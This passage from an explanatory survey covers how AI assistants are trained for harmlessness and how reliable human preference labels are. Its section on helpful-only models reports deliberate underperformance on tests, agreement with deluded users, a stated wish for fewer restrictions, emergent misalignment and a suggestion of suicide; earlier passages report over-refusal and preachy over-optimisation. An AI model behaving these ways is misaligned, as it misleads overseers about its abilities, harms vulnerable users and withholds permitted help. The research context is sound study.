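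To produce the training data, the fine-tuned model generated two responses to each of the 182,831 red-teaming prompts. A separate feedback model, usually a plain pretrained one, then received the conversation, a principle and the two responses, labelled A and B. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". The researchers again drew at random from 16 principles, which they found made the reward model more robust than using a single principle.

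The feedback model did not have to write out an answer. The researchers looked up the probabilities it gave to A and B and rescaled them to add up to one. If it gave A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2, with the rest going to other tokens, the label for A became 0.75. The loss for training a reward model on a label of this kind is

loss = −p log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − p) log σ(r_B − r_A)

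where p is the label for A, and r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores. When p is 1, this is the same loss as for a human choice of A, and it keeps falling as the gap between the scores widens. When p is 0.75, the loss is lowest at a gap of log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1 points. Training then has no reason to push the scores further apart. These soft labels gave much better results than all-or-nothing choices. The researchers suspected that this was because the feedback model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, so that an answer it gave 75% was right about three times in four.

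In another version, the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing between two responses. It then usually gave one response a probability close to 100%, and policies trained on these labels became more extreme. Limiting the labels to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and a limit of 40% to 60% helped more. With a label of 60%, the loss is lowest when the two responses' scores differ by only 0.4 points, so even a very confident judgement has a mild effect.

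The researchers trained one reward model on the 182,831 AI comparisons together with 135,296 helpfulness comparisons made by people, then used it for reinforcement learning in the usual way. People also wrote the principles, the worked examples and about a quarter of the red-teaming prompts.

### Reasons for using a helpful-only model

One reason the researchers state directly is that the method instructs the model to criticise and revise responses, so it needs a model that follows instructions. A plain pretrained model might continue a request for criticism with more requests, much as GPT-3 had answered one writing assignment with three others. This explains why the model needed helpfulness training, but not why it was trained only for helpfulness, since an HH model can also follow instructions.

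The case against starting from a helpful and harmless (HH) model is mostly an inference from Anthropic's earlier problems. Its HH models often met sensitive questions with a stock refusal because the comparisons used to train them had rewarded evasion. A flat refusal contains no harmful content to criticise, and revising it would probably produce another refusal, which the pretrained model would then learn to imitate. A helpful-only model engages with the question, even if its answer is harmful, so there is content to criticise and revise. The revisions of these answers were rarely evasive. The researchers do not report a trial in which an HH model wrote the first responses, so the size of the helpful-only model's advantage is unknown.

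They also used the helpful-only model for step-by-step judgements because, they said, it usually wrote better reasoning than a pretrained model. The comparison was again with a model that had no RLHF, and an HH model might have reasoned just as well.

A helpful-only model also made for a cleaner experiment. The researchers wanted to find out how far AI feedback could go without human labels for harm. They noted that a developer could mix human and AI comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness, but said they had avoided this to demonstrate the technique. They do not explain what this meant for the choice of model. However, an HH model had learned from about 44,000 human harmlessness comparisons, and if it had written the revisions, those human judgements would have indirectly influenced the new assistant.

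### Results under new instructions

Annotators compared 24 snapshots of the models taken during training, making 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. After the supervised stage alone, the constitutional model was more harmless than the helpful-only model but less harmless than the HH model, and it was less helpful than either. Reinforcement learning then made it significantly more harmless than both, without much loss of helpfulness. The version that used step-by-step judgements was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one without. Both versions almost never gave evasive responses.

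Part of this lead comes from a change in the annotators' instructions. In Anthropic's tests earlier in 2022, annotators had picked the more harmless response. This time the researchers told them to choose between equally harmless responses by preferring one that explained its objections over one that avoided the question. The HH model had been trained on comparisons made under the old instructions, which rewarded evasive answers that annotators now marked down. Its harmlessness rating fell in the later stages of training, probably because it was becoming more evasive. The gap between the HH model and the helpful-only model was also much smaller than in the earlier tests.

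Preferring an explanation to a refusal makes sense for an assistant people will use, but it means the harmlessness ratings depend on a response's manner as well as its harmfulness. In earlier red-teaming work, annotators had rated from 0 to 4 how far they had succeeded in getting a model to say something harmful. The researchers trained a model to predict these ratings, which did not depend on the new instruction, and applied it to 256 responses to each of 64 prompts. By this measure, the helpful-only model grew more harmful during training, while the HH model and the constitutional models grew less harmful. The HH model's training had therefore worked better than its rating in the new comparisons suggests. The measure is rough, since annotators may have used the scale differently from one another.

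The models differed in their starting points as well as their sources of comparisons. The constitutional models began reinforcement learning after a supervised stage, whereas the helpful-only and HH models began it as plain pretrained models. The results show that the whole method can match or beat RLHF with human harm labels, but not how much the AI labels contributed.

AI feedback did not prevent over-optimisation either. After too much training, the constitutional models scolded users or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to red-teaming prompts. This seems similar to the way Anthropic's earlier policies had advised unhappy users to seek therapy. The problem was easier to fix this time, because the researchers could reword the principles to discourage preachy or accusatory responses. They thought this improved the models' behaviour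 but did not measure the effect.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI later chose a similar starting point for its o-series models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the company first trained such a model for helpfulness "without any safety-relevant data" and then taught it the company's safety policies.

For this second step, OpenAI added the relevant policy text to each prompt and had the model reason about the policy before responding. A reward model with access to the policies filtered the responses. OpenAI then removed the policy text from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the filtered responses, so that it learned to recall and apply the policies without being shown them. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the same reward model scored responses to safety-related prompts. People wrote the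 policies but did not have to write or label any responses.

In Constitutional AI, the written principles affect the revisions and comparisons, but the assistant never trains on the principles themselves and has to infer them from examples. Under deliberative alignment, the model learns to include the policies in its reasoning. In OpenAI's main example, a user asked in a simple letter-substitution code for a way to take payments that the police could not trace. The model decoded the message, identified the code as an attempt to get around its rules, considered the policy on helping people break the law, and refused.

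Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment also differ in which model they train. OpenAI describes deliberative alignment's fine-tuning on safety data as incremental, which implies that it continues from the model already trained for helpfulness. Constitutional AI is often misread as doing the same, with a helpful-only model trained further until it is harmless.

Starting from a helpful-only model probably suits this method because the model's responses then depend on the policy it is given. A model already trained to refuse might do so regardless of the policy, and the new data would pass that tendency on. But even a model without safety-relevant fine-tuning has been influenced by its pretraining text, which contains plenty of writing about ethics and danger and may include examples of assistants refusing requests. In 2026, researchers fine-tuned several openly available pretrained models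 only on harmless mathematics conversations, and some of the resulting assistants still often refused harmful requests.

OpenAI reported that o1 resisted attempts to get around its safeguards better than GPT-4o and two competitors' models did, and that it was also better at answering the safe but dangerous-sounding questions in XSTest. But o1 differed from those models in much more than its safety training, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of its advantage came from deliberative alignment and how much came from being a more capable model with time to reason.

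#### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI's o-series models learned either to comply with a request or to refuse it, and small changes in wording could change which they did. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give the example of a technical question about igniting fireworks material from a distance. o3 answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the user asked for the same information more bluntly.

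For GPT-5, OpenAI kept the two stages of deliberative alignment but changed the reward. Two reward models score each response from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness and the other for safety, and the reward is the product of the two scores. A detailed answer that clearly breaks the content policy has a safety score of 0, so it gets a reward of 0 however useful it is. Suppose a bare refusal scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, while a refusal that gives a reason and suggests safe alternatives scores 1 and 0.7. The first gets a reward of 0.1 and the second 0.7. The model can therefore no longer do well by refusing everything, as Anthropic's early models did on red-teaming prompts.

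The researchers tested the change by training two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and sampled four responses to each. The new version was safer than the version trained to refuse on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on the rest. Among safe responses to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Much of this gain must come from better refusals, because a bare refusal gets the lowest score on that scale, while safety advice and alternatives earn credit.

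#### Helpful-only models as test subjects

Developers also keep helpful-only versions of their models for testing. When a model refuses questions about pathogens or computer attacks, testers learn little about what it can do, and somebody may later find a way around its refusals. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic therefore include results from helpful-only versions in the system cards they publish with their models, mainly for tests of dangerous biological and computing skills.

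### Does the order of training matter?

When a developer trains a model for helpfulness first and safety second, the safety training may undo some of the helpfulness training. Plaut (2026) tested both orders in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, using agents that work with software tools over several steps. The agents were tested on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which one language model simulates the tools and another scores the agent from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

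Most of the tasks are legitimate requests that call for care. In one, a user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without saying by how much. A 7-billion-parameter model guessed a new dose and entered it in the patient's record, scoring 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, the same model asked the user to confirm the dose, scoring 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

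Plaut used four openly available models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Their developers had already given them safety training, but they scored poorly on safety because they tended to act at the first opportunity without gathering information. Plaut trained them further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Plaut trained the models on half of the tasks and tested them on the other half. One language model scored the training data and a different one scored the results, to make sure that the models were not just learning the biases of a single scoring model.

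To measure how much of the safety training survived later helpfulness training, Plaut calculated

persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

Suppose a model scores 2.5 after safety training alone, 1.5 after helpfulness training alone, and 2.34 after safety training followed by helpfulness training. Its persistence is then (2.34 − 1.5)/(2.5 − 1.5), or 84%. Persistence did average 84% across the four models, at both training strengths Plaut tried. Results for single models ranged from 64% to 105%. A figure above 100% means that helpfulness training slightly improved safety, possibly by chance.

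Helpfulness training did not last nearly as well. When safety training followed it, only 11% of the helpfulness gains remained at one training strength and 4% at the other, and neither figure was clearly different from zero. Models trained for helpfulness and then safety behaved much like models trained for safety alone.

Plaut's second stage contained only safety comparisons, so this result may not count against the order that Anthropic and OpenAI used. Anthropic included helpful responses in the supervised stage of Constitutional AI and human helpfulness comparisons in the reward model, so its assistant never trained on harmlessness alone. Plaut's result suggests that mixing in helpfulness data matters a good deal.

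In Plaut's own experiments, however, training for safety and helpfulness together did not remove the conflict between them. Whatever the training order, models that gained more in safety lost more in helpfulness, and the combined training followed the same pattern. An agent can usually get full marks for both by using its tools to find out what is safe and then completing the task. The training data contained examples of this, including attempts by GPT-5.1, which scored about 2.5 for safety and 2.6 for helpfulness. The trained models did not learn this approach, perhaps partly because the combined training had far fewer usable comparisons than the other kinds.

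These results come from a single benchmark and fairly weak models. Plaut trained only a small set of added parameters, using a technique called LoRA that takes less compute than full training, and did not test PPO. Plaut also could not rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective, which would make anything learned before it seem to persist. Developers had already trained all four models for safety, so none of them resembled the helpful-only models that Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment start from.

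Earlier research on chat models had found that further training, even on harmless data, could weaken safety training and make models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Plaut sees no contradiction, because safety in ToolEmu mostly means checking before acting, while in the chat studies it meant refusing. For chat assistants, the earlier findings are a practical reason to leave harmlessness training until late, so that less training follows it.

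### Side effects of helpful-only training

A model that never refuses may differ from an ordinary assistant in other ways too. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied helpful-only versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini. The helpful-only GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 7% of the time when asked 44 questions designed to bring out malicious or unethical answers, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. In the most serious case, it suggested suicide to a vulnerable user, but the misaligned answers came from a few narrow areas and the model was not hostile in general.

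The researchers then studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to do one narrow thing badly, such as giving wrong advice about car maintenance, starts to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. After supervised fine-tuning on bad advice, the helpful-only GPT-4o became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. But when reinforcement learning rewarded bad advice, the helpful-only o3-mini became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. The researchers suggest this is because a model in reinforcement learning trains on its own responses, so its initial tendencies matter more than when it imitates somebody else's text. If that is right, a mistake in the reward could do more damage to a helpful-only model than to one that already has some safety training.

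Tests in 2026 covered five helpful-only models: three versions of Anthropic's Claude and two models based on Alibaba's Qwen. One of the Qwen models was often badly misaligned and recommended dangerous or criminal acts. The helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4 had much milder problems, such as occasionally saying it wanted fewer restrictions so that it could assist users better. Most of the five agreed with users who expressed delusions. It seems that training a model not to refuse requests can also make it less likely to contradict people.

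Some helpful-only models still refused requests. The helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused many harmful requests, and when it complied, it often expressed regret if the user asked about it afterwards. OpenAI's helpful-only o3-mini also still refused in some areas. Such refusals make a model less useful for measuring dangerous abilities, because evaluators can mistake a refusal for ignorance.

Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 arithmetic problems, along with a goal and information suggesting that a high score would get in the way of that goal. The helpful-only version deliberately gave wrong answers much more often than the ordinary version, which frequently recognised the situation as a test and did not underperform on purpose. A developer who relies on a helpful-only model to show its full abilities could therefore underestimate them, at least when the model has a reason to do badly.

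Many of these problems were avoidable. The researchers trained new helpful-only models on a written description of a consistent character, in addition to examples of compliance. These models were less misaligned, rarely expressed regret, and followed instructions to refuse harmful requests. They still tended to agree with deluded users, and some underperformed on purpose more often than before.

How much such flaws matter for harmlessness training depends on the method. In Constitutional AI, a flaw reaches the new assistant only if it appears in the helpful-only model's text, which researchers can read and filter before training on it. In deliberative alignment, OpenAI continues training the helpful-only model itself, so any tendency that the safety data does not correct could remain in the finished assistant.

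## How far human annotators agree, 2020 to 2026

Constitutional AI used no human judgements of harm, but it still learned helpfulness from people's choices between responses, and people don't always choose the same one. The usual measure is the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two people pick the same response. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so a rate of 73% is slightly closer to chance than to full agreement.

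| Project | Who judged the same comparisons | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Pairs of researchers | 73% (± 4) |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Pairs of annotators who produced training data | 72.6% (± 1.5) |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Pairs of annotators who produced no training data | 77.3% (± 1.3) |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | A researcher and an annotator | about 63% |

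Stiennon and colleagues set their own criteria for a good summary, but they disagreed with one another about which of two summaries was better in about one pair in four. InstructGPT's annotators agreed at about the same rate on a much wider range of tasks. OpenAI also hired a second group of annotators from the same companies without giving them the screening test, and they agreed with one another more often than the screened annotators did. A high agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that a company has chosen its annotators well.

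Anthropic's figure is the only one that compares people from two different groups. If researchers and annotators had different standards, agreement between them would be low even if each group agreed perfectly among themselves. The figure also comes from only about 320 comparisons, which the researchers suspected were unrepresentative because their reward model was several points less accurate on them than on the full test set. On the same comparisons, the largest reward model's choices matched the researchers' slightly more often than the annotators' did, although it was trained only on annotators' choices. A likely reason is that a model trained on many people's choices picks up what they have in common and few of their individual mistakes.

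### From agreement to accuracy

An agreement rate does not show how often annotators are right, but a few assumptions make an estimate possible. Suppose every comparison has one right answer, every annotator finds it with the same probability p, and annotators make their mistakes independently. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If two annotators each label a comparison correctly with probability p, independently of each other, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this to InstructGPT's agreement rate of 0.726 gives p of about 0.84. In 100 comparisons, both annotators would be right about 70 times, both would be wrong about 3 times, and they would disagree about 27 times. About 16 of every 100 labels would be wrong.

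A developer could collect three labels for each comparison and keep the majority choice, which is right when at least two of the three annotators are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.93

Taking the majority vote of three annotators cuts the error rate from 16% to 7%, but it triples the cost of each comparison, so a fixed budget covers only a third as many. OpenAI preferred quantity for InstructGPT and, to save money, had only one contractor label each comparison in most cases.

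The estimate assumes that annotators make mistakes independently and are equally accurate. Mistakes are not independent when annotators share a bias. Anthropic's annotators, for example, often preferred responses with broken web links. Two annotators who both make this mistake agree but are wrong, and a majority vote among three who share the bias would only confirm the mistake. People also differ in accuracy. If Anthropic's researchers and annotators were equally accurate, their 63% agreement rate would mean that each was right about 75% of the time. If the researchers were always right, it would mean that the annotators were right only 63% of the time.

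The most serious problem is that some comparisons have no right answer. Suppose everyone agrees on 45% of comparisons and people split evenly on the other 55%. Two annotators would again agree about 73% of the time, on all of the clear comparisons and half of the divided ones. A majority vote among three annotators would still produce a label for every divided comparison, but the label would depend entirely on which three people the developer asked.

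A developer would need at least four labels per comparison to tell which of these situations they were in. With three, all the annotators would agree on 59% of comparisons either way. With four, they would split two against two on about 11% of comparisons if annotators were wrong 16% of the time, and on about 21% if half the comparisons had no right answer.

The highest accuracy a reward model could reach depends on why annotators disagree. If every comparison has a right answer that annotators sometimes miss, a perfect reward model would match 84% of InstructGPT's labels. If people split evenly on more than half of the comparisons, no model could match more than about 73%. InstructGPT's reward models matched 72.4% of choices by the annotators whose labels they were trained on, which is well short of the limit in the first case and almost at it in the second.

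The reward models predicted the choices of annotators left out of training with 69.6% accuracy, almost as well as they predicted those of the annotators they were trained on, so most of what they had learned was common to the whole team. But the annotators all worked from the same instructions and could ask the same researchers questions, so the test does not show that people elsewhere would make the same choices.

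### Audits of Anthropic's public comparisons

Anthropic published its helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and other developers have used them to train more than 200 models. Three groups of outside researchers have since checked the data, each in a different way.

For *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, researchers in Montreal read conversations from the harmlessness data and judged the response marked as better in each. They read 400 to develop categories, then sorted another 4,200 chosen at random. Only 11.8% of the better responses were acceptable, meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained the harm. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for instance by misunderstanding the question or writing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful. One author judged each conversation, and nobody checked the judgments.

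Anthropic's annotators picked the more harmful of two responses, so the other was recorded as "better" however poor it was. These figures therefore do not show that the annotators chose badly. Unlike the separate safety labels that Meta and the *Safe RLHF* researchers collected, a comparison cannot record that both responses are bad.

The same researchers trained three small models on different parts of the data. They used old models that had no safety training, so any refusals would come from the comparisons. The "filtered" data leaves out every comparison whose prompt contains any of 50 words for groups of people, such as "Muslim" or "young". The table gives the share of XSTest's safe requests that each model refused, then the share of unsafe ones.

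| Training data | GPT-2 Large | Pythia 2.8B | OPT 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.1% / 1.4% | 0.1% / 1.0% |
| Full | 33.7% / 61.2% | 16.0% / 44.2% | 26.0% / 62.5% |
| Filtered | 23.2% / 49.2% | 17.2% / 39.3% | 21.4% / 59.3% |

Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness data, while "old" and "young" appear more often in the helpfulness data. After training on all the data, GPT-2 Large refused 92% of safe requests that mentioned African Americans but only 20% of those that mentioned older people. Filtering lowered the refusal rate for almost every group. It also reduced refusals of unsafe requests, so some of the change may come from having less harmlessness data. The refusal counts are crude because software searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also appear when a model apologises for not understanding.

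Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, used GPT-4 to relabel the comparisons. GPT-4 judged each comparison four times, seeing the prompt and both responses but not the original label. A comparison counted as "same" if GPT-4 picked the originally preferred response at least three times, and as "vague" if its votes split evenly. The published definition of "opposite" repeats the wording for "same", apparently by mistake, and presumably means that GPT-4 picked the originally rejected response at least three times.

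Of about 76,000 training comparisons, 68% were "same", 27% "opposite" and 3% "vague". The rest were toxic, duplicated or empty. Liu and colleagues kept only the "same" and "opposite" comparisons in a cleaned dataset, CHH-RLHF.

Their counts for the test data suggest that disagreement grows as responses improve. Among the comparisons they kept, GPT-4 reversed 24% of helpfulness labels for responses from Anthropic's first model, 32% for those from rejection sampling, and 45% for those from the weekly RLHF models. Anthropic's own reward models had also become less accurate from one batch to the next. In 39% of the harmlessness test comparisons, even the preferred response was toxic, close to the 43.7% in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*.

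An "opposite" label does not prove that an annotator made a mistake. GPT-4 was told to weigh helpfulness and harmlessness equally, whereas Anthropic's annotators had mainly judged one or the other. The published prompt always puts the originally preferred response first, so any habit of favouring the first or second option would distort the results. Asking the same model four times does little to correct its biases.

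In July 2026, Song, Watson and colleagues, in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, searched for labels that contradict those of similar comparisons. For each of 160,800 training comparisons, they found 15 others with similar prompts. They showed these to a language model one at a time, as solved examples, and measured how much each changed the probability the model gave to the recorded choice in the original comparison. They flagged the 8,500 comparisons (5.3%) where the change was most unusual. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked each flagged comparison against the similar one that contradicted it most, and confirmed a contradiction in 41% of these pairs.

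That figure applies only to the most suspicious 5% of the data. The confirmed contradictions involved 3,873 faulty comparisons, or 2.4% of the dataset. Gemini identified the flagged comparison itself as faulty in 32.4% of cases. When Song and colleagues repeated the procedure with randomly chosen comparisons, Gemini identified 14.9% of them as faulty, which is a better guide to the whole dataset.

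Even that estimate depends on how strict Gemini is, because no person relabelled the training data. The researchers repeated part of the work on the test data with models from two other companies, and any two of the three models agreed on only 60% to 68% of pairs. Gemini by itself confirmed 191 errors, at least two models agreed on 118, and all three agreed on 38. A model trained on the repaired comparisons predicted held-out human choices only about half a percentage point better than one trained on the originals.

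### Careless answers and unclear instructions

How to handle disagreement between annotators depends on its cause. If one annotator misreads a response, two others will probably outvote them. But if annotators understand the question differently, the majority vote only shows which interpretation is most common.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a probable case of annotator carelessness in PRISM, a public collection of people's ratings of chatbot responses. The chatbot had merely repeated the user's message, and the same annotator scored this response 47 out of 100 on one occasion and 1 on another. The low score is clearly right, so the annotator probably did not read the response properly when giving the 47.

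Vague instructions can lead even careful annotators to disagree. InstructGPT's annotators had to make sure that responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out that an annotator could apply OpenAI's policy, a personal view, or the standards of the wider community, and might not notice the difference. Coyne suggests that vague instructions partly explain the low agreement rates in RLHF research, but does not test this.

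The *Safe RLHF* annotators agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately than when they gave one overall preference. Anthropic's red-teaming annotators were given no definition of "harmful" and interpreted it very differently. Some asked the model about violent crimes, while another asked what it would write with alphabet soup.

Splitting judgements into separate criteria still leaves some ambiguity. One person may consider a response helpful if it is informative, another if it is comforting, and a third if it offers something practical to do. Ghafouri and colleagues note that each person may answer very consistently, so giving them the same comparison twice would not reveal these different interpretations. Researchers would have to interview them or compare patterns of answers across groups.

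### Experts with different standards

If carelessness and confusion were the main causes of disagreement, trained experts with a detailed rubric should agree well. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 responses that four language models had written to invented messages about mental health. They scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and potential harm. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales together and discussing practice examples.

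The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the responses and not from the raters. Under a common guideline, anything below 0.40 is poor. The psychiatrists' results ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Averaging all three scores improved reliability, but it did not exceed 0.56 for any quality.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about the responses that could do the most damage, those that might reinforce hallucinations or encourage suicidal thoughts, and least about responses to people with ADHD.

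In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a consistent way of judging. One looked first for direct harm and was fairly generous to responses that avoided it. Another cared most about whether the user would seek help, since a safe but cold response might make them close the chat. The third emphasised cultural context and how little information a chatbot has about the user's situation.

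The psychiatrists differed most over whether a response was clear enough about the limits of an AI system. The third psychiatrist gave high marks only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few did, and the third psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. The first psychiatrist was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. The third gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that the first gave a 4. Averaging the two scores gives those 163 responses a 3, which represents neither psychiatrist's view.

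Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would resolve the disagreement. Experts who talked until they agreed might only be conforming to the group, and somebody would have to give up a defensible clinical position. One psychiatrist told them that nothing like a blood test exists to identify a good response.

However, a developer could settle at least the dispute about limits by deciding whether its chatbot must always say that it is an AI. If the rubric included that decision as a rule, the psychiatrists would probably agree far more often, but they could agree on how to apply the rule even if it was bad for patients.

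The study's low numbers are also weaker evidence about RLHF than they seem, because the psychiatrists scored responses and did not choose between them. Ziegler and colleagues had found that people use scales differently, so a strict rater and a lenient one can give very different marks and still prefer the same response. Comparing preferences would not remove all the disagreement, since a psychiatrist who gives nearly everything a 2 has no preference between most pairs. The panel was also very small, and each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so the study cannot show how often they would have disagreed with themselves.

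### Answers without a settled preference

People disagree with themselves. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many survey respondents gave almost unrelated answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later. They seemed to have answered without having an opinion. Psychologists later found that people often form a preference only when somebody asks for it, using whatever the question brings to mind. For example, more people choose a treatment when it is described as having a 90% survival rate than when the same treatment is described as having a 10% death rate.

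Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the same thing happens in RLHF, and that researchers have spent years improving how they combine annotators' answers without checking whether the answers express preferences at all. They looked for cases in PRISM where one annotator had rated nearly identical exchanges more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

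In 44 of these cases, the prompt, the response and the model were exactly the same. The researchers sorted them by probable cause:

- In 25 cases, they judged that the annotator had no real preference. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.
- In 14, the annotator seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. One rated a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps seeing it as balanced the first time and evasive the second.
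- In 4, the annotator had probably misread something.
- In 1, the annotator seemed to hold a real but still unsettled view.

These proportions describe a small set of cases that the researchers picked because the scores conflicted, so they do not show how common empty answers are in general. The causes are also hard to tell apart. Someone who rates a greeting 10 and then 100 may have no opinion about greetings, or may be moving the slider without thinking. The researchers reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and depends on the subject and wording of the prompt.

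Researchers used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, to test the effect of wording. For three pairs of requests they considered equivalent, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to increase the reactor's power by changing boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. The annotator may have noticed only that the second request sounds more like engineering.

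In PluriHarms, such inconsistencies did not average out over many annotators. The more inconsistent half of the annotators rated requests as less harmful, by 13 points on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may come from the scale, because someone who rates almost every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has shown that removing these annotators would produce a better reward model.

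A stronger reply is that RLHF does not need fixed preferences. If someone would choose A over B 75% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model can represent that weak preference as a small gap in scores. The researchers accept this when the choice varies because different real considerations come to mind at different times. They object when it depends on wording or on which response appears first, because a model trained on such choices would learn the wrong thing.

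They also accept that many comparisons are not like this, since choosing between a clearly good response and a clearly bad one takes no deep convictions. Both of their datasets contain ratings, which are usually less stable than choices. Their argument applies best to contested judgements about harm, politics or emotional support.

### Whose judgement the labels represent

The "human preferences" used in RLHF come from a small and unusual group of people. InstructGPT's annotators were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI's researchers wrote the annotators' instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases, so the labels reflected the researchers' preferences too. The customers who supplied the prompts were not typical either, since many came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI's own employees. Annotators could also misjudge what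 a customer had wanted. The researchers acknowledged all this and did not claim that these were the right people to ask.

Whether disagreement among annotators matters depends on what a developer wants from them. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Annotators may act for the developer, making the choices its own staff would make if they had time. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority as representatives of the public, like a jury, to decide how the model should behave.

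How a developer should choose annotators and handle their answers depends on the annotators' role. If they act for the developer, it should pick people who share its judgement and overrule them when they get something wrong. If they provide evidence about medicine, it should pick doctors. If they represent the public, it should pick people at random and keep those who disagree with the researchers, because without them the sample would no longer represent the public.

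The agreement rate is a sensible check only in some of these cases. Annotators who act for a developer or judge a drug dose are all aiming at the same answer, so if they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. But if 60% of the public would find a joke offensive, two people picked at random would agree about it only 52% of the time, however careful they were. The useful finding is the 60% figure, which a majority vote would discard.

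Coyne places InstructGPT mainly in the first role, partly because OpenAI tended to reject applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. For InstructGPT, a low agreement rate would have been a failure. Coyne interprets Anthropic's looser instructions as a way to gather evidence from annotators. On this view, a 63% match with the researchers is not necessarily bad, because the annotators were not meant to copy them. But it is not clear what the annotators' choices were evidence of. Anthropic had picked a few dozen people for their writing, so they could not represent public opinion, and they often missed factual errors.

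Appealing to annotators' authority can also hide who is responsible. A company might claim to follow the public's judgement while writing the instructions, selecting the annotators and overruling them when it likes. Coyne therefore sees an advantage in openly treating annotators as the developer's agents, because the developer then remains answerable for any harm.

### Repeated labels and models of disagreement

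The simplest way to find out why annotators disagree is to repeat some of the questions. Developers can give the same comparison to several people to see where they disagree, then give it to one person again, with the wording changed or the responses in the opposite order, to see whether that person's preference is stable. To limit the cost, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating only a small subset. They recommend discarding or discounting answers that show no preference, and rewriting the question when its wording drives the answer. Screening annotators in advance would not help much, because their backgrounds and political views explained almost none of the inconsistency in PluriHarms.

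Statistical models can then make better use of the labels. The Bradley-Terry formula, for example, can include a reliability k for each annotator:

P(annotator picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(r_A − r_B)))

If one response scores a point higher than the other, a careful annotator with k = 1 has a 73% chance of picking it. The chance falls to 56% for a careless annotator with k = 0.25, and to 50% when k = 0. A reward model that estimates k for each annotator during training can give unreliable annotators less influence. This works for carelessness, but it assumes that everyone shares the same underlying scores. An annotator with unusual values would look unreliable, so the model would give their choices little or no weight.

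Jury learning, a method from 2022, avoids this by predicting each annotator's judgement separately. The developer then chooses a mix of annotators to form a jury, and their predicted judgements decide the result. For a filter that removes abusive comments, the jury might include more members of the groups that such comments target. The method has no rule for who should be on the jury, so the developer has to make that choice openly.

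Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their approach before they start, and keeping the ratings from each approach separate. A crisis hotline could then use the ratings that suit its work. A general chatbot could not easily do the same, because its next user might be curious or in danger. For such systems, the researchers propose treating strong disagreement between experts as a warning, so that the system responds more cautiously or passes the conversation to a person.

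Coyne would go further and collect different kinds of judgement in different ways. The developer could decide on tone, experts could check medical facts, a representative sample could judge offensiveness, and a public body could rule on whether the model should take sides in political disputes. This would cost more than a single process, and somebody would still have to decide how much each judgement counts when the judgements conflict.

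OpenAI's researchers considered training models that different groups could adapt to their own values. They thought no single model could suit everyone, but warned that a model adapted to one group could still affect people outside it.

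## Training against a flawed reward model, 2022 to 2026

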